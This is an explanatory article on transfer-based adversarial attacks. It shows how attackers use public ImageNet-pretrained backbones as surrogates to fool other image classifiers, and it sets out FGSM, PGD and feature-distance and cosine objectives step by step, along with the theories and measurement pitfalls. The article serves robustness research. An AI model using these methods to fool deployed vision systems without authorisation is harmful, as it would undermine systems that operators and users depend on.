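# Why ImageNet-pretrained feature extractors are used as shared representations in transfer-based adversarial attacks

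## What are transfer attacks and pretrained feature extractors?

A transfer attack is a way to make an image-recognition model give wrong answers without access to its weights. The attacker uses another model whose weights they do have, called the surrogate, to find a small change to an image that fools it. They then submit the changed image to the model they want to fool, called the target. The attack works because a change that fools one network often fools others too.

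Training a large image model from scratch takes many images and a lot of computing time, so developers commonly download a network already trained, usually on the ImageNet photograph collection, and adapt it to their own task. The part they reuse, called a feature extractor, turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Many image models therefore share the same extractor, and attackers can download it too. Attackers also use it against models that do not contain it, on the argument that ImageNet features are general enough to stand in for those of other networks.

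### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In the best-known one, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), the network GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after the researchers added a pattern too faint for a person to notice.

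Attacks usually limit the size of the change with a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the most the attacker may change any single pixel value. An ordinary digital image stores each pixel as three colour values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Software usually rescales these to the range from 0 to 1, so one step becomes 1/255. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value in the image at once by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 could end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A budget of 10/255 allows a change of about 4%. If x is the original image and x′ is the changed one, the limit is ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

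Budgets differ between studies. The benchmark *RobustBench* (2020) measured transfer at 8/255, while *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which compares more than a hundred transfer attacks, allowed 16/255. The same attack will look much stronger at the larger budget. Wang and colleagues also recommend saving the changed picture as an ordinary image file before testing it, because some studies have tested perturbations in fractions of a step, and image files can store only whole steps.

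Goodfellow and colleagues explain why so small a change can matter using the simplest case, a model whose score is a weighted sum of n pixel values. Moving each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect on the score therefore grows with n, even though the change to each value stays tiny. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels itself out, so its effect typically grows only with the square root of n. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the deliberate pattern moves the score about 388 times as far as typical noise does if all the weights are of equal size. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

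### Computing the perturbation

A loss function L(x, y) measures how wrong a classifier's answer on image x is when the correct label is y. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases, so the attacker can use its sign to decide whether to raise or lower that value.

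The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, spends the whole budget in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Each value goes up by ε where the gradient is positive and down by ε where it is negative. One step is cheap but crude, because the gradient at the original image is only a local guide, and after a small move a different direction may be steeper. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, starts from a random point within the budget and takes many small steps of size α, recomputing the gradient each time:

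xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any value more than ε from the original back to the nearest edge of the permitted range. If ε is 8, a value that started at 120 and reached 130 goes back to 128.

Mądry and colleagues compared FGSM and PGD on a network they had trained to resist attack, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD. They also restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which they took as evidence that an attacker using only gradients will seldom do much better than PGD. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still describes FGSM as underestimating a model's worst-case vulnerability.

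Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong answer t beforehand and lowers L(x, t) instead, so t replaces y and the plus sign becomes a minus. Targeted attacks transfer much less well. Wang and colleagues tested both forms of a method that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image before computing each gradient. With the standard network ResNet-50 as surrogate, the untargeted form ran for 10 steps and fooled another standard network, VGG-16, on 96.8% of images. The targeted form made VGG-16 give the chosen answer on 27.2% of images, even though it ran for 300 steps.

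### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD need the gradient, which can't be computed without the model's weights. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies an attack as white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box if they have little or none, and grey-box if they have something in between, such as knowing the model's architecture but not its weights.

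A black-box attacker may still be able to send images to the target and see its outputs. Some methods use the returned confidence scores to estimate the gradient, and others search using only the predicted labels. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A transfer attack can work without any queries. The attacker runs a white-box attack on the surrogate and hopes that the resulting images also fool the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines the setting strictly: the attacker has full access to the surrogate, has no access to the target's weights or gradients, and sends the target no queries while computing the perturbation. Some attackers train their surrogate to imitate the target, which may itself take queries. They can avoid this training by using a public pretrained network.

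Some of Wang and colleagues' results show that success on the surrogate does not reliably predict success on the target. They computed every perturbation on ResNet-50 at 16/255 and recorded the share of images that fooled each network. I-FGSM repeats FGSM in small steps, much like PGD without the random start. OPS, a recent method, computes its gradients over many randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the image. ViT is a vision transformer, which has a quite different design from the other two networks.

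| Attack | ResNet-50 (the surrogate itself) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |

When the step is repeated, success on the surrogate slightly more than doubles, but success on both targets falls. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the perturbation exploits quirks that only ResNet-50 has. Newer attacks such as OPS largely overcome the problem, at least in the favourable setting where surrogate and target have both learned the same 1,000 ImageNet classes. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warned that the success of a transfer attack depends heavily on how similar the two models are, and models that contain the same weights are about as similar as two models can be.

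### Backbones, heads and three kinds of target

ImageNet is a collection of photographs gathered through web search engines and checked by paid workers. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). An "ImageNet-pretrained" network has usually been trained on the smaller set used in the yearly competition, which has 1,281,167 training images, each with one of 1,000 labels. The labels are mostly objects and animals, including 120 breeds of dog.

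A network trained on these images has two parts. The feature extractor f, also called the backbone, is by far the larger. In ResNet-50 it has about 23.5 million weights and turns an image into 2,048 numbers. The head h, often a single layer, turns those numbers into one score per class, so the whole model computes h(f(x)) for an image x. A developer who wants to sort images into ten new classes replaces the old head, which scores only ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with a new one that has about 20,000 weights.

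Training takes less computation if the developer freezes the backbone f and adjusts only the new head until the loss on the new images is low. *Headless Horseman* (Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues, 2020) writes this as minimising L(f(x; φ), y; ω) over ω alone, where φ is the backbone's weights and ω is the head's. In fine-tuning, the developer starts from the same φ but lets training change both φ and ω. Some papers also use "fine-tuning" for training a head on a backbone that never changes, but the important difference for an attacker is whether the backbone's weights have changed.

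This gives three kinds of target. Suppose that the attacker has downloaded f.

- **Same backbone, frozen.** The target computes h′(f(x)), and only the new head h′ is unknown. The attacker can work out exactly which features h′ will receive from any changed image.
- **Backbone fine-tuned from the same weights.** The target computes h′(f′(x)), where f′ began as f and then drifted. The attacker knows where it started but not how far it has moved, or in which direction.
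- **Separately trained.** The target computes h′(g(x)), and the weights of g do not descend from those of f. The network g may have the same architecture as f or a different one, and it may have learned from the same photographs or from X-rays. All the attacker has to go on is resemblance.

In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) call an attack on a frozen or fine-tuned target grey-box if the attacker knows at least which public backbone the developer chose. The attacker may also know the developer's training images, the number of layers in the new head, or whether the developer froze the backbone. To compare these cases, they trained 352 models from 21 public backbones, tuning every weight in some and only the added layers in others. Most of those backbones had learned from ImageNet photographs without the labels,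 so "ImageNet-pretrained" need not mean trained to name the 1,000 classes.

Separate training weakens the transfer of an attack even between networks with the same design and training data. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues trained a second copy of their attack-resistant CIFAR-10 network, using the same method but different random starting weights. Seven steps of PGD computed on the original network cut its accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0%, while seven steps computed on the second copy cut the original's accuracy only to 64.2%. Perturbations computed on a copy trained without attack resistance left it at 86.0%. These figures are weak evidence of how often transfer succeeds now, because the target was trained to resist attack and the attacks of that time were weaker than today's.

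### How researchers measure success

Some papers report the target's accuracy after the attack, often called robust accuracy, where a lower number means a stronger attack. Others report the attack success rate, which is the share of images that fool the target. If the success rate is computed over all test images, as in the formula Arakelyan and colleagues use, the two numbers add up to 100%, and the success rate includes images the target would have misclassified anyway. A target that classifies 78% of unmodified images correctly therefore shows a "success rate" of 22% before any attack.

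Such a floor probably appears in one column of Wang and colleagues' benchmark. Four different attacks succeed between 39.7% and 40.8% of the time against a defended model, while the same four succeed between 17.7% and 38.9% of the time against the undefended network Inception-v3. Most likely, the defended model misclassifies a large share of the images even without an attack. Reporting clean accuracy, the accuracy on unmodified images, settles such questions, and *RobustBench* lists it next to robust accuracy for every model.

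Comparing accuracy under attack with clean accuracy is still not enough, because almost any disturbance lowers a model's accuracy. The fair comparison is with random noise of the same size. Abdelkader and colleagues reported results for both attack and noise on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a frozen ImageNet backbone and a new head, which they attacked at 8/255. The classifier's error was 22.10% on untouched images, 44.38% with random noise of equal magnitude, and 66.19% under attack. The attack added 44 percentage points of error, but noise alone added 22, so about half of the attack's apparent effect required no knowledge of the backbone. Noise also did much more damage than the argument from weighted sums would suggest, which is a reason to measure the noise baseline on each target rather than assume it is small.

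Larger perturbation budgets make the problem worse. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) describes untargeted attacks at 16/255 as the common protocol for measuring transfer. It adds stricter tests because this protocol overestimates transfer, both by distorting the image heavily and by counting any error as a success. The stricter tests reduce that overestimation.

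## Why would ImageNet features stand in for those of other models?

Against a separately trained target, an attacker needs some reason to expect that an image which disturbs a public ImageNet network will disturb the target too. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, gave such a reason for the network VGG-16. Their argument has four steps:

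1. Networks trained on ImageNet learn general features that are useful for other images and other tasks.
2. Developers therefore build many other vision systems on ImageNet backbones.
3. Distances between VGG-16's features agree well with how different two images look to people.
4. An image pushed as far as possible in this feature space, within the perturbation budget, should therefore upset any deep network, whether it classifies images, finds objects in them or labels every pixel.

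The attack changes the image so that the output of one middle layer of VGG-16 moves as far as possible from its original value.

ImageNet networks are also convenient because their weights and training photographs are public. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, add that the dataset contains most of the common categories in real life. An attack on features needs no labels and doesn't depend on the target's classes, which the attacker may not know. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, found that many supposedly black-box attacks rely on the target's training data or number of classes, which inflates the measured transfer. Even an attack that uses only features has the advantage of shared training data when both the surrogate and the target were trained on ImageNet.

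### How general are the features?

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, defined the generality of features learned on one task as the extent to which they can be used for another. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They copied the first few layers of the A network, froze them, and trained new layers on top to classify B. If this network did as well as the one trained on B from the start, the copied features were general, at least with respect to B.

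Layers one and two transferred from A to B almost perfectly. Layer three lost a little accuracy, and layers four to seven lost more. As a control, the researchers copied layers from the B network and retrained the rest on B. Accuracy also fell when they split this network in the middle, because neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other and the retrained layers could not recover the fit. This effect caused most of the loss in layers three to five. Specialisation in A's classes was the main cause only in layers six and seven. The middle layers, which attackers often use, are therefore more general than the drop in accuracy suggests. Features transferred less well between man-made and natural classes, even though both sets were ImageNet photographs.

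*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) tested 16 ImageNet networks on 12 other image datasets, including food, textures and aircraft. Simple classifiers trained on the features just below each network's classification head tended to be more accurate when the network was more accurate on ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.99. Fine-tuning the whole network instead gave a correlation of 0.96.

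These correlations show which networks have better features, but they don't measure how much ImageNet training helps. On two datasets, it hardly helped. Inception-v4 identified car models with 92.7% accuracy when trained from scratch and 93.3% when it started from ImageNet weights. For aircraft models, the figures were 88.8% and 89.0%. Kornblith and colleagues concluded that ImageNet features are "less general than previously suggested".

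They also found that some common ImageNet training settings changed a network's ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, but changed the usefulness of its frozen features about as much as swapping the best network for the worst. The correlation of 0.99 appeared only after they retrained every network with the same settings. Among the publicly available versions, which are what an attacker would download, the correlation was low and not statistically significant.

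All these experiments measure whether features are useful for a new task, but attack papers often take them as evidence that different models share features. Zhang, Li and colleagues, for example, cite Yosinski and colleagues for the idea that middle layers "presumably extract general features", and add that different models may share them. Yosinski and colleagues observed that the first layers of nearly all networks trained on natural images learn to detect edges and patches of colour, whatever the dataset or training goal. However, their copying experiment does not test whether two networks have similar features in the middle layers.

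*Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) hypothesizes that early layers build up features that suit the data, while later layers process them further in ways peculiar to one model. Attacks would then transfer best from the layer where this change happens, since earlier layers have not yet formed the concepts of the classes. But the paper identifies that layer by finding where attacks transfer best, so testing the hypothesis requires an independent way to identify the layer.

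### How many systems use these backbones?

Kornblith and colleagues report that by 2018 developers were using ImageNet-pretrained backbones in object detectors such as Faster R-CNN, and similar backbones in systems that divide an image into regions. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) calls it standard practice to start from ImageNet weights when training images for such tasks are scarce.

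This makes it more likely that an attacker's downloaded model shares weights with the target, but this reasoning doesn't apply to targets without those weights. Developers who want accuracy also have good reason to change the weights they download. In Kornblith and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning outperformed a frozen backbone in 179 of 192 combinations of network and dataset.

### Do feature distances track visible change?

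Comparing two images pixel by pixel is a poor way to measure how different they look. Blurring a photograph can change its appearance a lot but its pixel values only a little. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) tested whether distances between network features are a better measure. People were shown a small image patch with two distorted versions of it and chose the version closer to the original, producing 484,000 judgements. Feature distances agreed with these choices better than the standard formulas did. This held for several architectures and for networks trained with or without labels, but networks with random weights did much worse.

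The distortions included blur, noise, compression and the output of image-processing software, but not adversarial perturbations. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) tests these on metrics such as LPIPS, which Zhang, Isola and colleagues built from network features. Perturbations too small to see could reverse which of two images a metric rated as more like a third. *R-LPIPS* (2023) also notes that metrics built on deep features inherit the networks' sensitivity to adversarial perturbation.

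Naseer and colleagues' attack depends on feature distance failing to track visible change for some images. If it tracked visible change for every possible image, an invisible perturbation could move the features only slightly. The human judgements are good evidence that the features capture what matters in ordinary images, but they do not explain why an invisible change that moves VGG-16's features should also move another network's.

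### Why VGG-16?

Naseer and colleagues have some evidence that distorting features helps an attack transfer. They ran I-FGSM, the repeated form of FGSM, on Inception-v3 and tested the images on Inception-v4. With more steps, the images distorted the features less and fooled Inception-v4 less often.

But the choice of surrogate mattered even more. Inception-v4 classified 97.7% of the unmodified images correctly. The researchers attacked it at 16/255 with MI-FGSM, which uses labels rather than features and adds momentum to I-FGSM by carrying over part of the gradient from earlier steps.

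| Attack and surrogate | Inception-v4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| MI-FGSM on ResNet-152 | 49.9% |
| MI-FGSM on Inception-v3 | 47.1% |
| MI-FGSM on VGG-16 | 18.7% |
| Feature distortion on VGG-16 | 6.2% |

Switching from Inception-v3 to VGG-16 lowered the target's accuracy by 28 percentage points, and switching from labels to features lowered it by another 12 or so. Naseer and colleagues also report that their attack did not work with Inception and ResNet because it could not distort those models' features enough within the budget.

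The success of VGG networks as surrogates is hard to reconcile with this argument. If attacks transferred because ImageNet features are general, the networks with the most useful features should make the best surrogates. VGG networks are generally less accurate than ResNet and Inception, and by Kornblith and colleagues' results their features should be less useful too. Naseer and colleagues call VGG's success "both intriguing and puzzling". A possible clue comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023), which cites earlier evidence that feature distances can match human judgments less closely as a network's classification accuracy rises. But that evidence concerns how people judge ordinary distortions, and it may not carry over to how other networks respond to adversarial ones.

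### Three meanings of "shared representation"

The argument runs together three different claims:

- ImageNet features are informative about other kinds of image.
- Other models' features react to the same pixel changes.
- Other models contain the same weights.

Two features can be equally informative and still respond differently to the same change in an image. Suppose that two pixels, u and v, have the same value in every natural image, and that one network uses u as its feature while another uses v. The two features are then equally informative for any task on natural images, but an attacker who raises u alone changes the first network's feature and not the second's. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are often nearly equal, so there are many ways for networks to get the same information from different pixels.

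In an example with real networks, Salman and colleagues trained ImageNet backbones to keep their predictions stable under small perturbations, then froze them and trained new heads for 12 other image datasets. On CIFAR-10, these backbones reached 95.5% accuracy, compared with 81.3% for ordinary ones. They also did better on the other 11 datasets, though by less than a quarter of a percentage point on three of them. A backbone can therefore be more informative than an ordinary one even though its training has made it less sensitive to small changes. CIFAR-10 is the clearest case because, for most of the datasets, the best backbone was trained to resist much smaller perturbations.

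Ordinary networks differ in their sensitivities too. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the I-FGSM images fooled ResNet-50 almost every time but seldom fooled ViT, although both models had learned the same ImageNet classes. The success of OPS suggests that such networks share some sensitivities, but the attacker has to find them and cannot assume that whatever affects the surrogate will affect the target.

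A target that shares the extractor's weights will compute the same features from an adversarial image, although a new head may still give the right answer. If the target has different weights, there must be some reason why separately trained networks would become sensitive to the same things, and researchers have proposed two.

### Fragile features that many models learn

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that images contain patterns that are good clues to the right label but that a tiny change can reverse. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, where E means the average over images:

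E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

A useful feature is robust if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Ilyas and colleagues call useful features that fail this test "non-robust". Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use non-robust features as readily as robust ones. Two networks trained on images from the same source are likely to learn many of the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses these shared features in one network will also reverse them in the other.

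To show that such features exist, the researchers perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a standard network gave a chosen wrong answer, then relabelled the image with that answer. An image labelled "dog" might still look like a cat to a person. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary ones. When they picked the wrong labels at random, the new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, they gave all images of a class the same wrong label, so that everything a person could see pointed to the wrong answer. A network trained on these images still scored 43.7%, accuracy it could have gained only from the perturbations.

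Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on a strict dataset of this kind, made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from this dataset. The theory predicts this result, though five architectures are a small sample. The theory does not cover all adversarial examples, however. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that do not transfer, and found that networks could not learn to classify from them.

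The theory applies to models trained on images from the same distribution, so it gives no reason to expect that the fragile patterns that help separate dog breeds will also matter to a model trained on X-rays.

Networks trained on the same images can still learn different features, depending on how they were trained. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built one set of images that contained only the fragile features of a network trained with labels, and another that contained only robust features. They trained new networks on each set, once with labels and by three methods that need none, and then trained a linear head on each network's features. On CIFAR-10, the robust images gave at least 79% of the accuracy of ordinary images with every method, while the fragile images gave as little as 31%. Adversarial examples also hardly transferred between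 networks trained by different methods.

This limits what an attacker can expect from a network such as VGG-16, which was trained with labels. Many public backbones, including most of those Arakelyan and colleagues tested, were trained without labels and may share few fragile features with VGG-16, even if they were trained on the same photographs.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features are entangled with robust ones, and uses this connection to make targeted attacks that transfer well. If that is right, there is some reason to expect networks that rely on the same visible features to share fragile ones too. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this reason is weak when the training methods differ.

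### A common shape of the data

Chen and Liu (2023), in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, start from the shape of the data. Most possible combinations of pixel values look like noise. Natural images, on a common assumption, occupy only a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all combinations. Chen and Liu describe a classifier with two classes as the product of two functions, and the sign of f(x) is its answer:

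f(x) = f_b(x) · φ(x)

The function f_b is positive for images nearer to one class and negative for images nearer to the other. The function φ depends on the distance d(x, G) between the image and G, the model's learned version of the surface:

φ(x) = (r − d(x, G)) / (r + d(x, G))

Here r is a fixed distance. On the surface, φ equals 1 and f_b determines the answer. φ shrinks with distance from the surface and turns negative beyond r, which reverses the answer. If r is 4, an image at distance 2 has φ = 1/3 and keeps its label, while an image at distance 6 has φ = −0.2 and gets the wrong label. An attacker can therefore make the model misclassify an image by pushing it further than r from the surface.

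Two models with the same φ reverse their answers at the same distance from the same surface. Chen and Liu prove that, if the classes are also far enough apart, every adversarial example for the surrogate fools the target too. The original image must lie in a region that the surrogate has learned to assign to some class, even if it is the wrong one. That would explain why Papernot and colleagues found in 2017 that even inaccurate surrogates can produce attacks that transfer.

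The proof assumes that surrogate and target have learned the same surface, which is what the ImageNet argument has to establish. Chen and Liu give conditions under which adversarial examples do not transfer when φ differs between the two models. Their guarantee is also weaker for ReLU networks, a standard type of neural network, which can only approximate these functions. For these networks, the perturbation is certain to lower the target's confidence but may not change its prediction. If an attacker uses an ImageNet network to try to fool an X-ray classifier, the theory implies that success depends on whether the two have learned similar surfaces around X-ray images, and ImageNet training gives no obvious reason to think they have.

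### What "domain-invariant" means

Some papers seem to avoid this problem by describing their attacks as domain-invariant, domain-agnostic or cross-domain. A domain is a kind of image data with its own statistics and labels, such as photographs or X-rays. In these terms, "domain" can refer to the images used to train the attack, the images the attacker perturbs, or the data the target model learned from.

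*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) and Zhang, Li and colleagues both train a generator, a network that produces a perturbed version of an image in one pass, but they vary quite different things.

| Test | Generator's training images | Surrogate | Images attacked | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cross-Domain Transferability*, main test | Paintings, comics or X-rays | ImageNet classifier | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet classifier |
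| *Cross-Domain Transferability*, harder test | Paintings, comics or X-rays | Chest X-ray classifier | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet classifier |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet classifier | Birds, cars, house numbers and others | Classifiers for those images |

In the main test of the 2019 paper, success rates reached about 99%. The generator was trained without any ImageNet photographs, but the surrogate and the target were both trained on them. This shows that an attacker does not need the target's training images if they have a network trained on similar ones. When the surrogate was a chest X-ray classifier, success rates were much lower, though still above those of random noise.

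Zhang, Li and colleagues' test is the most relevant one for using ImageNet features against other kinds of model, because both the attacked images and the target model come from outside ImageNet. They point out that pixel values vary about twice as much in ImageNet as in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, so a generator trained on one may be poorly suited to the other. They also found that when they gave VGG-16 a photograph of a bird, one part of a middle layer picked out the bird while another part responded in a strongly biased way. To address these problems, they randomly vary the brightness and contrast of the training images, and average over all the parts of the layer to find the regions of the image that matter most.

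## How is an attack computed from features, without labels or a head?

PGD works by increasing a loss, usually one that measures how wrong a classifier's prediction is. An attacker who has only a backbone has no classifier with which to compute that loss, and may not know which labels the target uses. Feature-based attacks keep PGD's repeated steps and its projection back into the budget, but replace the loss with a score that depends on features. Below, fₖ(x) is the output of layer k of the backbone for image x, and z denotes the features passed to the head.

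### Moving features away from their original values

The simplest score is the squared distance between the features of the changed image x′ and those of the original. Naseer and colleagues maximise it at one layer of VGG-16:

D(x′) = ‖fₖ(x′) − fₖ(x)‖²

Naseer and colleagues use the layer conv3.3, the last convolution in the third of the network's five blocks. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, it outputs about 800,000 numbers. The attacker supplies the original image, the backbone and the budget. The algorithm computes the gradient of D with respect to the pixels, moves each pixel value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, clips the result to the budget, and repeats this up to 100 times. They also tried distorting several layers at once, which took much more computation and hardly improved the attack.

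Naseer and colleagues add random noise to the original image before computing the first gradient, because an attack that started from the image itself would never move. D is zero there, which is its minimum since a squared distance cannot be negative, so the gradient is zero for every pixel. They prefer noise to a hand-designed transformation, which might bias the result. Ordinary PGD also starts from a random point but doesn't need to, because the gradient of the loss on a label is usually nonzero at the original image.

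Arakelyan and colleagues measure a change of direction in place of distance. Their "backbone attack" maximises

1 − cos( f(x), f(x′) ), where cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine is 1 if two lists of features point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Multiplying all the features by the same positive number does not change it. The attack computes the original image's features once and holds them fixed, then takes PGD steps on the changed image. It uses the backbone's final output, which is what the head of a target with the same frozen backbone would receive. The cosine is at its maximum when x′ = x, so this attack needs a random start too.

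Cosines can mislead if the features of all images share a large common part. Suppose that two quite different images have features (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98, which suggests that they are nearly identical. Subtracting the average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, found that some backbones have features of this kind. They estimate the average μ from a set of training images and minimise the centred cosine:

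cos( f(x′) − μ, f(x) − μ )

Pulfer and colleagues use vision transformers as backbones. These cut an image into small patches and produce one list of features for each patch, plus another, called the class token, for the whole image. The attacker can apply the formula to the class token, the patch features or both. In their tests on frozen backbones, attacking the patch features did the most damage overall. They save each attacked image as an ordinary image file and reload it before testing. Their printed algorithm starts from the unmodified image, where the gradient is zero, so if followed literally it would change the image only through rounding errors. However, they describe their method as PGD, whose standard form includes a random start.

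### When does a feature shift change the answer?

These scores reward any large movement of the features, but the target's answer depends on its head. A linear head gives class j the score wⱼ·z + bⱼ, where wⱼ is a list of weights and bⱼ is a constant called the bias. If the head currently chooses class c, its margin over class j is the difference between their scores:

mⱼ = (w_c − wⱼ)·z + b_c − bⱼ

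When the attack shifts the features by Δz, the margin changes by (w_c − wⱼ)·Δz. The answer therefore changes if, for at least one other class j,

(wⱼ − w_c)·Δz > mⱼ

The shift has to remove the whole margin, so its length must exceed mⱼ / ‖wⱼ − w_c‖, the distance from z to the boundary between the two classes. Its direction also matters, because only the component perpendicular to the boundary, pointing across it, reduces the margin. In ResNet-50's 2,048-dimensional feature space, a shift in a random direction typically has only about 1/45 of its length along any given direction.

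A backbone with two inputs and two features shows the difference. Its features are z = (3x₁, x₂), and the image is x = (0.2, 0.2), so z = (0.6, 0.2). The attacker can move x a distance of at most 0.3. The head is either A, which outputs the sign of z₁, or B, which outputs the sign of z₂. Both outputs are positive for the original image.

To maximise squared feature distance, the attacker uses the whole budget on x₁, because a unit change there moves the features three times as far as a unit change in x₂. The largest possible shift is 0.9 along z₁. A negative shift moves the features to (−0.3, 0.2), which overcomes A's margin of 0.6 and flips its answer but leaves B's margin of 0.2 unchanged. A positive shift moves them to (1.5, 0.2) and flips neither answer. Both shifts give the same squared distance, so the attacker cannot use it to choose the one that flips A's answer.

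Minimising the cosine instead pushes x through the origin, which is 0.283 away and just within the budget. On the other side, the features point in exactly the opposite direction, so the cosine is −1. The furthest such point within the budget is about x = (−0.012, −0.012), where the features are (−0.036, −0.012) and both heads' predictions flip.

But the attack succeeds only because both heads change their answer at zero. Suppose B has a bias of 0.05, so it answers with the sign of z₂ + 0.05. After the cosine attack, this sum is still positive, at about 0.038, and B keeps its answer. An attacker who knew about head B could have flipped its answer by lowering x₂ by 0.3, which brings the sum to −0.05.

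| Attack | Features afterwards | Head A | Head B | Head B with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, negative direction | (−0.3, 0.2) | flips | same | same |
| Squared distance, positive direction | (1.5, 0.2) | same | same | same |
| Cosine | (−0.036, −0.012) | flips | flips | same |

Real attacks usually limit the change to each pixel separately, which makes the random start more important. If x₁ and x₂ could each change by up to 0.3, the squared distance would be largest at all four combinations of +0.3 and −0.3. One combination flips both A and B, two flip one head each, and one flips neither. The gradient of D has the same signs as the initial noise, so the noise determines which combination the attack reaches. An attacker who cannot query the target cannot tell whether that combination fools it.

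A cosine attack is guaranteed to change the predicted class if it reverses the features completely and the linear head has no biases, because every class score then changes sign and the highest becomes the lowest. With centring, the reversal is about the average features μ instead of zero, and a two-class head's prediction flips if its decision boundary passes through μ. Real backbones may not allow a complete reversal, though. ResNet-50's final features are averages of ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so the uncentred cosine between two images' features cannot fall below 0.

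### Giving the shift a direction

An attacker who has labelled images from the target's task can estimate where its classes lie. Abdelkader and colleagues average the features of each class to get its centre, or centroid, μⱼ. They then measure the distance from an image's features to every centroid and treat these distances as if they were class scores:

dⱼ(x′) = ‖f(x′) − μⱼ‖

Abdelkader and colleagues use an image's distances from the class centroids as its class scores. If an image is 2 units from the centroid of its own class and 5 from another, the other class gets the higher score. Minimising the usual classification loss for the true label increases the first distance and reduces the second, which pushes the image away from its own class and towards the others. Their printed formula maximises this loss, but their text describes minimising it, and only minimising has the intended effect.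 The method needs no head, but it needs labels to compute the centroids and to identify the image's own class. In their tests, it worked about as well as PGD with access to the surrogate's head.

Abdelkader and colleagues' other method needs no labels from the target's task, because it borrows ImageNet's. The attacker runs the public network with its original head, even if the image belongs to none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and ranks the classes by score. They choose one below the top, say the runner-up, and use targeted PGD from a random start to make the network give that answer:

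minimise L( S(x′), i )

Here S is the complete ImageNet classifier and i is the chosen class. The attacker hopes that a shift large enough to change the predicted ImageNet class will also cross a decision boundary of the unknown head.

Abdelkader and colleagues found that attacks transferred better when they used classes to which the network already assigned a high probability, rather than more remote ones. They suggest that the features that are easiest to disturb on the surrogate are also the easiest to disturb on the target. The margin condition suggests that a likely class could still fail. For a photograph of a dog, the runner-up may be another of ImageNet's 120 breeds, and a head that only separates dogs from cats and trucks could give both breeds the same label. The direction towards a more remote class may be more useful, but the attacker may not get far along it within the budget.

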